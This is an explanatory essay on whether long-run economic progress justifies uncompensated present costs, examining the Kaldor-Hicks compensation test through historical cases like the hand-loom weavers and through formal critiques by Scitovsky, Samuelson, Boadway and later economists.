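# The Kaldor-Hicks compensation test across generations: does long-run progress justify present costs?

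## The question and the ideas it rests on

The Kaldor-Hicks compensation test is a rule from welfare economics, the branch of economics that ranks economic arrangements by how well off they leave people. Under the test, a change counts as an improvement if those who gain could fully compensate those who lose and still be better off, even if they pay nothing. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed it in 1939, and others have since applied versions of it to trade reforms, public works and taxes. Most discussions of the test assume that the winners and losers are alive at the same time, but many large economic changes impose costs on living people and bring much of their benefit after those people have died.

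### The hand-loom weavers

Cotton weaving in early nineteenth-century Britain is a well-documented case. Until at least 1806 almost all cotton weavers worked at hand looms, mostly in their own homes, and manufacturers paid them by the piece. The power loom then moved the work into factories. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, Allen (2017) estimates that power looms wove 5 per cent of cotton cloth in about 1815 and 95 per cent in about 1845. At its peak, in 1820, the hand trade employed 240,000 people.

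Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, use a wage series in which a hand-loom weaver's weekly earnings fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while those of factory workers in the same industry stayed at around 120. Prices did not fall as much, and the weavers' real pay more than halved. A parliamentary committee of 1835 calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by 1818–1825, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat.

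The power loom explains only part of this fall. Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813, against more than 200,000 hand-loom weavers, and average pay across the cotton industry had already dropped from 200 pence in 1806 to 150 in 1815. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and the number of weavers kept rising while pay fell, so crowding probably caused some of the early decline. The power loom then removed any prospect of recovery.

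Other industries offered little relief. Acemoglu and Johnson find that real wages across the economy were largely flat until 1820 and probably did not start rising until some time in the 1830s. Working people shared widely in the new prosperity only after about 1850. A weaver who was thirty in 1806 would have been seventy-four by then. A century after the power loom took over, British people were far richer than the weavers had been, and mechanised industry was a large part of the reason. What, if anything, would make the weavers' loss acceptable given these later gains?

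### Changes that harm nobody

The question arises only because some people lose. Economists call a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. When no such change is possible, the economy is at a Pareto optimum. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, pointed out that an economy has indefinitely many optima, which differ in how they distribute wealth, and some may be very unequal. Kanbur (2005), in *Pareto's Revenge*, gives the standard complaint that the Pareto rule provides no ground for calling society better off when a government takes a dollar from a billionaire and gives it to a pauper.

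Almost no real reform is a Pareto improvement because, as Hicks explained, any ordinary change in economic policy alters some price, which helps people on one side of the market and hurts those on the other. Cheaper bread, for example, helps people who buy bread and hurts people who own wheat fields. Economists of the 1930s argued over the example of Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, in 1846. The repeal is still one of the most admired trade reforms. Using a model of the British economy, Irwin and Chepeliev estimate in *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel* that it left the top 10 per cent of earners worse off and the other 90 per cent, who spent more of their income on food, better off.

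In principle a government could tax a policy's winners and pay its losers until nobody was worse off. Sallee (2019), in *Pigou Creates Losers*, asked whether this could work for a petrol tax meant to cut carbon emissions. A government cannot see how much each household loses from the tax, so it has to base the payments on things it can see, such as income, and two households with the same income may drive very different distances. Sallee derived a condition for full compensation that links the size of the overall gain to how well these visible facts predict each household's loss, and the petrol tax fails it. No feasible set of payments fully compensates everyone, and plausible ones leave a large fraction of households worse off. These households all live in the same country in the same year, which should make compensation easier than it would be across generations.

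### Adding up different people's satisfactions

If nearly every reform has losers, a natural way to judge one is to weigh the losses against the gains. Before the 1930s many economists did this using marginal utility, the extra wellbeing a person gets from one more unit of consumption. It usually falls as a person grows richer. A second coat, for example, matters less than the first. This seems to imply that a pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, and that moving money from rich to poor raises total wellbeing as long as production does not suffer. The Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou argued along these lines in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He added that much of a rich person's satisfaction comes from being richer than others, and that this satisfaction survives if all the rich lose income together. He conceded that the argument would be in doubt if the rich had an inborn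 capacity to get more satisfaction from the same income.

Lionel Robbins (1932) argued that falling marginal utility describes how one person ranks different uses of their own goods, and gives no common scale for comparing two people. Observers who disagree about whether A prefers bread to tea can ask A, or watch what A buys. But asking can't settle whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, since each may claim to be the more satisfied and nobody can look into both minds. Robbins imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his own caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. We might find this hateful, Robbins wrote, but we could not show that it was false. The comparison therefore "has no place in pure science". He added that even if someone could measure total satisfaction, it would not follow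 that society ought to increase it.

Many economists took this as a ban on comparing people at all, but Robbins protested that they had misread him. In a 1938 comment, which Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes at length, he described his own politics as a "provisional utilitarianism" and said that political calculations which do not treat people as equals are in most cases "morally revolting". He wanted economists to keep making comparisons but admit that the assumption of equal capacity for satisfaction is an ethical one. He opened the comment, reprinted as Robbins (1997), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, by calling the practical implications of the dispute "very slender". Even on his reading, an economist cannot say, as a scientific finding, that the repeal of the Corn Laws did more good than harm.

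The compensation test was meant to fill this gap. According to the encyclopedia entry *Welfare Economics*, the economist Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the repeal was a gain to the whole community only if one treated everyone it affected as in some sense equal. Kaldor replied that no such assumption was needed, because it was enough to ask whether the winners could pay the losers in full and still be ahead. That question is about sums of money, which observers can count. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* illustrates the convention with two people. If one gains two dollars from a change and the other loses one, the net gain is a dollar, whatever they feel about it.

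### Growth, baselines and generations

Judging changes that take a century requires a few more ideas. The first is compound growth. Each year's growth builds on the growth of earlier years, so small differences in the annual rate eventually produce very large differences in income. Over a hundred years, growth of 1 per cent a year multiplies income by 2.7, growth of 2 per cent by 7.2 and growth of 3 per cent by 19.

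Growth also affects marginal utility. If later people are much richer, an extra unit of consumption probably does less for each of them than for someone alive now. One common formula, which Kanbur sets out, takes social welfare to be the sum of the logarithms of everyone's incomes. Under it, an extra unit of income counts in inverse proportion to the recipient's income, so a unit given to someone seven times as rich counts for a seventh as much. Formulas like this make the sort of comparison that Robbins called an ethical assumption.

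Any statement about gains and losses also needs a baseline to compare the change with. The choice matters a good deal for the weavers, because mechanised spinning had already raised their pay by flooding the market with cheap yarn and greatly increasing demand for weavers. Allen estimates that between 1793 and 1817 they earned 93 per cent more than they would have if the pay pattern of the 1770s had continued. A weaver in 1820 had lost more than half his real income since 1806, but measured against the 1770s, part of that loss was the end of a windfall. The right baseline for judging the power loom is what weavers would have earned in 1820 if nobody had built it, rather than their pay in either earlier period, and historians can only estimate that.

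Finally, generations overlap. A child born today may live to meet people who will be alive well over a century from now, and at any moment the young, the middle-aged and the old trade, lend and pay pensions to one another. People a hundred years apart mostly never meet, but a chain of people who do meet connects them. Economists study such chains with overlapping generations models, in which each generation lives for a limited time and overlaps with the next.

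### A project that costs 100 and pays 1,000

Suppose a project costs people alive today 100 and gives people living a century from now 1,000. Both are sums of money with the same purchasing power, measured against the baseline without the project, and nobody in the years between gains or loses anything. The gain is ten times the loss, but money growing at about 2.3 per cent a year would also multiply tenfold in a century, so the gain is less overwhelming than it looks. How to discount distant sums is a separate dispute.

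The compensation test can be applied to changes over time in two quite different ways. In one, the same people lose today and gain tomorrow. Hicks later claimed that if a society always adopts changes that pass the test, almost everyone will probably be better off in time. The mechanisation of cotton spinning is a fair example. It put hand spinners out of work, and there were riots in 1779, but the boom in weaving soon absorbed much of the displaced labour, and many former spinners took up the loom. Some of the women may never have found work as good, but the record of the trade as a whole was enough to persuade contemporaries. The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821, after weavers' pay had collapsed, he added a chapter to his *Principles* retracting this view.

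In the other version the losers and the winners belong to different generations, as in the project that costs 100. Almost everyone who pays will be dead when the 1,000 arrives, so no later luck can make up their loss, and the people who benefit do not yet exist. The weavers' case falls between the two versions. Someone who was fifteen in 1806 was fifty-nine in 1850 and may have had some good years, while the older weavers had none.

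### Three questions in one phrase

People who say that progress justifies its costs may mean that the winners could compensate the losers. The project's gains are large enough for this, because 1,000 would cover 100 and leave 900 over, but the winners would have to find some way of sending resources back a hundred years.

They may instead mean that the losers will gain in the end. That is a forecast about particular people, and only evidence about those people can settle it. The project's losers never gain, because the example is set up that way, and the weavers mostly did not gain either. Acemoglu and Johnson quote an estimate by the economic historians Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth that wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with the new productivity. A society may be able to afford full compensation and still leave its losers poor until they die, and losers may also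 recover without anyone paying them.

Or they may mean that the burden is fair. Hicks held that whether to pay compensation in a given case is a matter of distribution, on which no principle will satisfy everybody. But he was uneasy about this, and wrote that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". He also reported the hard-boiled answer that people should allow for such risks when they choose a trade, and thought it probably decisive for ordinary inventions. Someone who took up the loom in 1795 would have found that hard to do, because power looms did not become profitable until several years later.

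A judgement about fairness also depends on who the losers are, which the totals do not show. The repeal of the Corn Laws hurt the best-off tenth of the country, whereas the power loom hurt people who would soon struggle to buy food. Weighting losses by income helps account for that difference, but Kanbur argues that weights are not enough. For example, a reform might give 100 to one poor person and take 30 from another who is equally poor, for a net gain of 70. A redesigned version gives each of them 30, a total of 60, because the redesign costs 10. The first version is better on a simple measure of total poverty. Kanbur prefers the second, and would give up the extra 10 so that nobody who is already poor becomes poorer.

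## How the compensation test works and where it contradicts itself

Kaldor set out his test in a four-page note in September 1939. The repeal of the Corn Laws passed if the country could have compensated the landlords in full and still left everyone else better off. Whether the landlords should actually receive the money was, he wrote, "a political question" on which an economist had no special standing (reprinted in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law).

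The repeal of the Corn Laws is an awkward example. Irwin and Chepeliev estimate that it cost landowners 3 to 5 per cent of their income, raised the incomes of workers and owners of capital by about 1 per cent, and left British welfare as a whole roughly unchanged. Britain traded on such a scale that buying more foreign grain pushed up its price, and selling more cotton cloth to pay for it pushed down the price of cloth, which cancelled the gain from freer trade. The top tenth of earners, who had 38 per cent of national income, lost about 1.4 per cent, while everyone else gained between 0.3 and 0.6 per cent. On those figures the winners could not quite have covered the losses. But part of what Britain lost went to foreign farmers and foreign buyers of cloth, and the total would probably be positive if their gains counted too. Anyone applying the test therefore has to decide first whose gains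 and losses to include.

Hicks published his version three months after Kaldor's, in the same journal. He compared the older method of adding up satisfactions to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Nobody can combine the readings without giving each thermometer a weight, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer one set of weights to another, even equal weights. He proposed to look only for waste instead. He first defined a "permitted reorganisation" as a change that harmed nobody. Since ordinary reforms always hurt someone, he widened the term to cover any change that would allow the government to compensate the losers and still leave a net advantage. He thought this made welfare economics "immune from positivist criticism", meaning the charge that its conclusions depend on the economist's politics.

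Hicks also had practical reasons to worry about the victims of progress. Governments had usually pushed reforms through amid a clash of interests and without compensation, and he thought the victims numerous enough "to give all sound policy a bad name". He also worried that economists who deplored a reform's effect on the losers would acknowledge its efficiency but reject it in practice, and could easily come to judge every measure by its distributive effects alone. He advised economists to consider each reform together with some compensation, such as a rearrangement of taxes, that would make it roughly harmless. An economist of 1820, for example, might have judged the power loom together with a tax on mills to support the weavers. Hicks wanted economists to count as a loss any production that the compensation discouraged, and he expected many reforms with small gains to fail on these terms.

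### Putting a sum of money on each person

To apply the test, an economist needs a figure for each person's gain or loss, and Hicks supplied two in the early 1940s. The compensating variation is the sum of money that, taken from or given to a person after a change, returns them to their earlier level of welfare. It is positive for winners and negative for losers. The equivalent variation is the sum that would do as much for a person's welfare as the change would, if the change did not happen. Lozada (2021) writes both as equations. Let v(p, i) be the welfare a person reaches with prices p and income i, with the subscript 0 for the situation before the change and 1 for the situation after it. Then:

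v(p₁, i₁ − CV) = v(p₀, i₀)

v(p₀, i₀ + EV) = v(p₁, i₁)

Suppose a family has £100 to spend and always spends half of it on bread, and the price of bread falls by 36 per cent. Under the standard formula for such tastes, the family now needs £80 to live as well as it did before, so its compensating variation is £20. At the old price it would have needed £125 to live as well as it does now, so its equivalent variation is £25. The two differ because £20 at the new price is worth as much to the family as £25 at the old price.

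Under the usual version of the test, a change passes if the sum of everyone's compensating variations is positive. Take a town of 1,000 people in which a reform gives 900 people a gain of 10 each and costs the other 100 people 60 each. The gains come to 9,000 and the losses to 6,000, so the net gain is 3,000 and the reform passes. Each winner could hand over 6.67, enough to give every loser 60, and keep 3.33. The reform would fail only if the losers lost 90 or more each. The sum is the same whether the 100 losers are the richest or the poorest people in the town, and if nobody pays them, they are each 60 worse off.

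Wealth still affects the result, because nobody can offer more than they have. In Lozada's example, a theft passes the test if the thief is rich enough to have paid the owner's price and still be glad to have the object, but fails if the thief wants it just as much and is too poor to pay.

Textbooks often add a companion rule, the Hicks test, which uses equivalent variations. As Glick and Lozada (2021) explain in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, a policy passes the Kaldor test if its supporters could compensate its opponents and still be ahead. It fails the Hicks test if its opponents could compensate its supporters for giving it up and still be ahead. The two tests seem equivalent, and for a while economists treated them that way.

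### A change that passes in both directions

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky found that a change and its exact reversal can both pass the Kaldor test. In a simple example, Adam and Eve are the only people in an economy with two goods, A and B. Adam prefers A, and his utility is 2a + b, where a and b are the amounts he has. Eve prefers B, and her utility is a + 2b. The numbers only record how each of them ranks their own options, and the argument never compares Adam's number with Eve's. The economy can be in situation x or situation y.

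| Situation | Adam has | Eve has | Adam's utility | Eve's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 A | 6 A and 6 B | 8 | 18 |
| y | 6 A and 6 B | 4 B | 18 | 8 |
| The goods of y, shared differently | 5 A | 1 A and 10 B | 10 | 21 |
| The goods of x, shared differently | 10 A and 1 B | 5 B | 21 | 10 |

A move from x to y makes Adam better off and Eve worse off. Adam could then give Eve 1 unit of A and 6 of B, which would leave them with utilities of 10 and 21. Both would be better off than in x, so the move passes the compensation test.

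Now suppose the economy is in y and someone proposes a move to x. Eve gains and Adam loses. Eve could give Adam 6 units of A and 1 of B, which would leave them with 21 and 10, both higher than in y, so this move also passes the test. An economist who relied on the test would therefore recommend moving from x to y and then back to x. Scitovsky called this kind of result absurd.

Neither situation is wasteful, since in each no swap between Adam and Eve would help both. The contradiction arises because each situation's stock of goods suits the other's distribution of wealth. Situation y has plenty of good B, which suits an economy where Eve is rich, as she is in x. Situation x has plenty of good A, which suits an economy where Adam is rich, as he is in y. Each stock therefore looks better from the other situation than it does once people are living with it. Relative prices reflect this, since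 a unit of A trades for half a unit of B in x and for two units of B in y.

Changes of this kind are common. A country that opens its ports to foreign grain gets more bread but has to export more of something else to pay for it. The total of one good rises while the total of another falls, which is the condition under which Scitovsky's reversal can occur.

### Scitovsky's double test and Samuelson's frontiers

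Scitovsky's remedy was to run the test in both directions. A change counts as an improvement only if society could share out the new goods to make everybody better off than before the change, and could not share out the old goods to make everybody better off than after it. This removes the contradiction, but in the cases that caused it, neither x nor y counts as an improvement on the other.

Paul Samuelson showed in 1950 that the double test has a fault of its own. He used the utility frontier, a curve that the French economist Maurice Allais had introduced in 1943, according to HET Website's *The Paretian System*. The frontier for a given stock of goods shows the highest utility Eve can reach for each level of Adam's, if society can divide those goods in any way. With the goods of x, the frontier runs from (0, 22), where Eve has everything, through (20, 12) to (26, 0), where Adam has everything.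 With the goods of y, it runs from (0, 26) through (12, 20) to (22, 0). The two curves cross where each person has a utility of about 14.7. Both people can do better with the goods of y when Eve is the richer of the two, and with the goods of x when Adam is.

In the third row of the table, which we can call z, Adam and Eve share the goods of y so that their utilities are 10 and 21. A move from x to z passes the double test, because no way of sharing the goods of x makes both of them better off than in z. But z and y contain the same goods, and a transfer turns one into the other. The double test therefore ranks z above x but cannot rank y against x, even though society could reach the same outcomes from y as from z.

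Samuelson's own condition compares all the possible outcomes at once, and ranks one situation above another only if its whole frontier lies outside the other's. A harvest that brings more of every good meets this condition, but few policies do. He also showed that a rise in national income does not prove that the frontier has moved outward. For example, at the prices of x, and counting in units of B, the goods of y are worth 13 and those of x are worth 11, so the move to y looks like growth. At the prices of y, the goods of y are worth 22 and those of x are worth 26, so the same move looks like a decline.

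Even when the frontier has moved outward everywhere, we may learn little from that about how people actually live. Lozada points out that a change can pass a version of the Kaldor test stated in goods rather than money while making everyone worse off. Suppose Adam and Eve start in x and the economy moves to a state with 11 units of A and 7 of B, where Adam gets all the B and Eve gets all the A. Their utilities fall to 7 and 11, but the change still passes because society could share the larger stock to give them utilities of 10 and 20.

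### The Boadway paradox

Economists who do cost-benefit analysis usually add up compensating variations in money instead of mapping utility possibility frontiers. In 1974 Robin Boadway showed that this sum can give the wrong answer even where the compensation test in terms of goods is consistent.

In z and y, Adam and Eve divide the same 6 units of A and 10 of B. Both allocations are efficient and a move between them is a pure transfer, so no payment can make both people better off than they were. Yet the move from z to y appears to create a surplus when values are measured in units of B. In y, a unit of A costs 2. Adam has goods worth 18 and would need only 10 to be as well off as he was in z, so his compensating variation is 8. Eve has goods worth 4 and would need 10.5, so hers is −6.5. The sum is 1.5. On the way back, a unit of A costs 0.5. Eve's compensating variation is 6.5 and Adam's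 is −2, which gives a sum of 4.5. Moving in either direction seems to make society richer, even though the total quantity of each good stays the same.

The calculation is mistaken because it assumes that the payment would not change prices. After the move from z to y, a payment of 6.5 from Adam would fully compensate Eve if prices stayed the same. But at those prices she would spend all her money on good B and want 10.5 units, while the economy contains only 10. Her demand would raise the price of B, so 6.5 would no longer be enough.

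The New Palgrave entry also reports a result that Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson published in 1990. When an economy moves from one efficient position to another, the sum of compensating variations is never negative and is usually positive. An economist who relies on this sum will therefore find a surplus in almost any large redistribution of wealth.

One repair is to count resources instead of money. Baqaee and Burstein (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity with Heterogeneous Agents*, calculate how far the economy's productivity could fall after a change before it became impossible to leave every household at least as well off as before. If productivity could fall at all, the change has created something to share. For the move from z to y, the possible fall is zero, which is correct. Graaff proposed something similar in 1989, working out whether compensation would be possible in an imaginary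 economy with less productive capacity.

Scitovsky's reversal still occurs after this repair. By Baqaee and Burstein's measure, Adam and Eve could throw away about 15 per cent of their goods after moving from x to y and both still be as well off as they were in x. The same is true of the move back from y to x. Baqaee and Burstein accept that the ranking can depend on the starting point and see this as part of the method's appeal. The starting point is the actual state of the economy, which the analyst does not choose, and the measure rises only if everybody could agree that there is a surplus. This is a fair defence for a single reform, but a weaker one for a society that uses the test repeatedly, as Hicks's later claim about the long run supposes, because each change without compensation alters the starting point for the next.

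### When the contradictions vanish

These problems disappear under certain conditions, which much applied work relies on. If there is only one good, society can compensate the losers if and only if the total has grown. If there are many goods but their relative prices do not change, they behave like a single good, and adding up gains and losses in money gives the right answer. The sum is also right if people do not switch between goods as prices change, or if everyone has the same tastes and spends in the same proportions at every level of income. Baqaee and Burstein show that when households have tastes of this last kind and face the same prices, their measure, the sum of compensating variations and real national income all agree.

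A new bridge will hardly change the price of bread, so its planners can add up compensating variations without much worry. The mechanisation of weaving made cloth cheaper relative to food, and a century of economic growth changes relative prices far more. The example of a project that costs living people 100 and gives 1,000 to people a century from now avoids these contradictions only because it treats both sums as amounts of a single good. In a real case, an economist would have to say what the 1,000 consisted of and whether the losers would have wanted it.

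### Paid or unpaid

Even if relative prices stay fixed and the contradictions do not arise, the test faces a dilemma. If the winners in the town of 1,000 people do pay the losers, the reform and the payments together harm nobody, so the Pareto rule is enough to recommend the package and the compensation test adds nothing. If they do not pay, 100 people are 60 worse off, and the possibility that their neighbours could have compensated them gives them no reason to accept the loss. Equitable Growth's *Efficiency, inequality, and the costs of redistribution* gives the example of workers who lose their jobs when a country lowers its tariffs. The change counts as efficient because the winners could compensate them, even if nobody does. The test is appealing because it suggests a change that everyone could accept, but as Hendren (2020) observes in *Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum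 weights*, that appeal arguably holds only if the transfers take place.

The standard reply is that the test was never a complete guide to action. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, concluded that it is best regarded as a test of economic efficiency. On this reading, the 3,000 means that the reform creates something to share, and the town still has to decide how to share it. This is useful because, if the sum had been negative, no set of payments could have made the reform acceptable to everyone, and the town could have dropped it without arguing about fairness. Kaldor took this view when he left the landlords' compensation to politics.

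Critics doubt that efficiency can be separated so cleanly from distribution. Blackorby and Donaldson, whom Lozada quotes, wrote that an idea of efficiency that does not depend on the distribution of income "makes no sense in real-world economies". The Adam and Eve example gives this some support, since the direction in which a surplus appeared depended on which of them was rich at the start. Lozada thinks both sides are partly right. An economist can keep efficiency separate from distribution by defining it by what is possible, but one of Lozada's draft titles calls this separation "a Pyrrhic victory". Under that definition, any increase in one good with no decrease in another counts as efficient, even if everyone ends up worse off.

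Robbins, whose arguments had prompted the search for the test, defended the repeal of the Corn Laws without it. According to HET Website, he wrote in 1981 that he would justify the repeal by the benefits of wider markets and the greater freedom of choice they bring. That defence also relies on a value judgement, but he made it openly.

The reply shows that the test is informative, but its users often want more than information from it. A town council that knows only that the reform creates a surplus of 3,000 still needs a reason to impose a loss of 60 on each of 100 people. The reason might be that the losers are rich, gained from earlier reforms, or will gain from the next one. These are claims about the people involved, and the surplus is not evidence for or against any of them.

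### What it costs to pay

The dilemma assumes that the winners could compensate the losers without losing any money in the transfer. Governments usually cannot do this, because people respond to the income taxes that fund the transfer by earning or reporting less. Hicks insisted in 1939 that economists take this loss into account, and Hendren worked out a way to do so. He multiplies each person's gain or loss by what it costs the government to provide one more dollar to people at that person's income level, and adds up the results.

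Hendren combined all United States income tax returns from 2012 with existing estimates of how people change their earnings when taxes change. Giving an extra dollar to low earners through a tax credit costs the government about $1.15, because some of them adjust their earnings to claim more of the credit. Giving a dollar to high earners by lowering their tax rates costs only about $0.65, because they then earn more and pay some of the money back in tax. By changing the tax schedule, the government could take a dollar from the poor and give about $1.77 to the rich. The numbers depend on how strongly people respond to taxes, but Hendren finds that giving a dollar to the poor costs more than giving one to the rich whatever the size of that response.

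With these weights, if the town's 900 winners have high incomes and its 100 losers have low ones, the gains count for 9,000 × 0.65, or 5,850, and the losses for 6,000 × 1.15, or 6,900. The reform now fails by 1,050. If the winners are poor and the losers are rich, it passes by 6,450, more than twice the original surplus. Hendren's weights favour the poor, but he derives them from how much the government would lose in carrying out the compensation that the test imagines, given the taxes already in force, rather than from a view about fairness.

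Hendren estimates that American economic growth between 1979 and 2012 was worth about $15,000 per household, rather than $18,000, once he allows for the cost of spreading the gains evenly. He also finds that the United States, despite its higher average income, could not reproduce Austria's distribution of income by changing its tax schedule.

Losses can also be hard to compensate because of where people work. In slides on the same research, Baqaee and Burstein estimate how China's growth from 5 per cent of the world economy in 2008 to 20 per cent in 2023 affected the United States. They treat each type of worker in each industry as a separate group and calculate what remains after the winners compensate the losers. If the government could pay compensation without changing anyone's behaviour, the United States would gain about 1 per cent, or slightly less if workers could not change industries.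 If the government had to raise the money through tariffs and workers could not change industries, the country would lose about 1 per cent, even if the government could direct the money to the losers. If the government could not do that either, the country would need to be about 20 per cent more productive to leave everyone as well off as before.

These estimates concern winners and losers who are alive at the same time and pay taxes to the same government. When the winners are not yet born, their payments would also have to reach people who lived before them.

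## Do uncompensated losers gain in the long run?

Hicks argued in 1941 that a society that adopts every change that passes the compensation test, and no others, will probably leave almost everyone better off in time, even if the winners never compensate the losers. This was his answer to the objection that winners rarely pay. He reasoned that someone who loses from one reform gains from the next, so later gains would probably outweigh a weaver's uncompensated loss.

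In a passage quoted in *Does dynamic market competition with technological innovation leave no one behind?* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2025), Hicks wrote of a "strong probability" that "almost all" would be better off in the long run than if the community had run on some other principle. He thought the claim sound, although waiting for the result might take "more patience, perhaps, than we ought to ask". In 1984 the trade economist Max Corden named the idea Hicksian optimism. He wrote that everyone, rather than almost everyone, would probably be better off eventually.

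Other economists had already relied on the idea, usually with reservations. *An Exchange on the Compensation Principle in Resettlement* (Cernea and Kanbur 2002) reprints some of their remarks. Harold Hotelling wrote in 1938 that refusing progress because it hurts some people would mean siding with the handweavers who tried to wreck the power looms. He trusted the law of averages to even out the benefits of many improvements "to some extent, but never completely", and thought that people who suffered serious hardship must get compensation, or at least enough to live on. In 1947 A. M. Henderson, discussing whether taxes or tolls should pay for a bridge, accepted that gains and losses would even out if changes were numerous and random. Since they might not be, he preferred to charge the bridge's users.

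Hicks later lost faith in the test. Glick and Lozada (2025), in *The Flawed Welfare Foundations of Pro-Free Trade Arguments*, quote a 1975 article in which he doubted that anyone has reason to care about "potential welfare". They also quote Paul Samuelson, who told an interviewer late in life that most economists had always relied on "a vague law of large numbers". Samuelson suspected that Ricardo had trusted chance to favour wages in the long run, and called this "a comfortable wishful guess".

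### One reform after another

Suppose the town of 1,000 people adopts a long series of reforms, each of which gives 900 people 10 each and costs the other 100 people 60 each, and chance alone picks the losers every time. A person then gains 3 per reform on average. Six wins make up for one loss, so a person ends up behind only if they lose in more than one reform out of seven. Their chance of losing in any one reform is one in ten, so by the law of large numbers they are very unlikely to end up behind if the series is long enough.

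| Reforms adopted | People worse off than at the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 12% |
| 100 | 7% |
| 500 | 0.1% |

Hicks's claim holds in the last row. The average gain grows in proportion to the number of reforms, while the typical effect of luck grows only with its square root. After five reforms, the average gain is 15 and luck typically raises or lowers a person's total by 47. After 500, the average gain is 1,500 and the typical effect of luck is about 470.

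The table also shows that fewer people end up worse off as reforms accumulate. If the town adopts one reform a year, a fifty-year working life contains fifty, and 12 per cent of people retire poorer than they began. If reforms of this size come once a decade, the same working life contains five, and 41 per cent retire poorer. At that rate the town would need 5,000 years to reach the 500 reforms in the last row.

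In practice losses seldom fall at random. Suppose that 80 of each reform's 100 losers come from the same 200 people, perhaps because they have little schooling or live far from the growing industries. Each of these 200 has a 40 per cent chance of losing from any reform and loses 18 per reform on average, while each of the other 800 gains 8.25. Every reform still produces a surplus of 3,000 and passes the test. But anyone whose chance of losing from each reform is above one in seven can expect to lose overall, and this becomes more certain as the town adopts more reforms.

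Trade theory gives a reason to expect the same people to lose repeatedly. Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson proved in 1941 that, in a simple model, opening a country to trade lowers the real earnings of whichever resource is scarce there. In a country with plenty of capital and relatively few workers, freer trade makes labour-intensive goods cheaper, which pushes wages down and the return on capital up. The next tariff cut lowers the same workers' wages again. Economists now use more realistic models, as Glick and Lozada acknowledge, but the simple one helps explain why a second round of liberalisation might not repair the damage of the first.

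People also die before their luck evens out, and luck hardly matters when costs come before benefits. Suppose that every 25 years the town pays 100 for a project that returns 1,000 a century later. The first four generations pay 400 between them and receive nothing. Each later generation pays 100 and receives 1,000, so after a thousand years 36 of the 40 generations have gained. "Almost all" the people who ever lived in the town have then gained, but nobody who was alive when it adopted the policy has.

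### Portfolios of projects

Polinsky (1972), in *Probabilistic Compensation Criteria*, formalized the intuition for bundles of changes. If gains and losses fall on people in an effectively random way, a government can replace compensation for each change with an expected gain from the whole bundle, and each person's chance of ending up worse off is close to zero. Polinsky also assumed that no loss or run of losses would be large enough to "bankrupt" a person and keep them from benefiting from later changes.

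That assumption matters a good deal in the town. A household with no savings goes bankrupt if it loses in any of the first six reforms, because it has not yet gained the 60 needed to cover the loss. Even when the losses fall at random, 47 per cent of people lose at least once in that time. They cannot use their expected gain over 500 reforms to cover the loss unless they can borrow against it.

Zerbe and Scott, in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, want economists to give up the compensation test and defend cost-benefit analysis by its results over a whole portfolio of projects. Their rule is to adopt every project whose benefits exceed its costs. They tested it by running a simulation 10,000 times with different numbers and up to 100 projects in each run. A lottery picked who benefited from each project, and everybody paid for it in proportions taken from the American income tax.

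After about 20 projects, roughly 90 per cent of people were ahead, and further projects did not raise the figure. High earners were less likely to come out ahead, because the top tenth of taxpayers paid about 70 per cent of the costs but had the same odds in the lottery as everyone else. When Zerbe and Scott divided the costs equally, the share of winners rose towards 100 per cent. Even when planners forecast so badly that 40 per cent of the chosen projects cost more than they were worth, 78 per cent of people still came out ahead on average.

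The results were more sensitive to repeated winning. Zerbe and Scott let each win raise a person's chances in the next lottery and each miss lower them. At least nine people in ten came out ahead in 91 per cent of runs with adjustments below 10 per cent, but in only 60 per cent of runs with adjustments up to 30 per cent. With stronger adjustments, outcomes varied so widely that, in their view, nobody could assume the portfolio would benefit everyone. They add that heavy costs can leave poorer people able to pay less for the benefits of later projects, so later cost-benefit studies give their interests less weight.

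Other features of the simulation also favor the long-run claim. The average project costs half of what it yields, and losers lose only their share of the tax, not a trade or a home. Everything also happens at once. Zerbe and Scott argue that adding time would change nothing, because each project would still have a positive present value, which is what its future benefits, minus its costs, are worth today. They are right about the total, but a person who pays for a project in 2026 will not receive the benefits it produces in 2126.

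### Insurance bought in advance

Losers might also protect themselves before a change arrives. Mukoyama (2023), in *In Defense of the Kaldor-Hicks Criterion*, imagines two equally large groups whose members each receive 5 units of goods in each of two periods. In the second period the government may carry out a policy that gives everyone in the first group 11 extra units and takes 1 unit from everyone in the second. Without any protection, the policy would leave each person in the first group with 16 units that period and each person in the second with 4.

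Mukoyama then lets them trade in the first period. A likely winner can sell a likely loser a claim that pays one unit only if the policy goes ahead. When the policy is very improbable, the claim costs almost nothing. Winners are willing to sell because they pay only if they have become rich, when a unit matters less to them. Each loser ends up holding 6 claims. If the policy goes ahead, the winners pay out 6 units each, and everyone has 10. More generally, both groups gain from such a policy exactly when the winners' gain exceeds the losers' loss, which is the Kaldor-Hicks condition. Compensation is only hypothetical in the Kaldor-Hicks test, but here the winners actually pay it, without any action by the government.

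The result weakens as the policy becomes more likely, because the claims become more expensive. In Mukoyama's example, the losers' expected lifetime welfare first rises with the probability of the policy and then falls. The result also depends on who can buy the claims. Mukoyama notes that very rich people can probably hedge against a tax increase, while unemployed workers can hardly hedge against a cut in their benefits. A weaver in 1800 had no market for insurance against the power loom. Winners who are not yet born also cannot sell claims to present losers.

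### A growing economy that leaves someone behind

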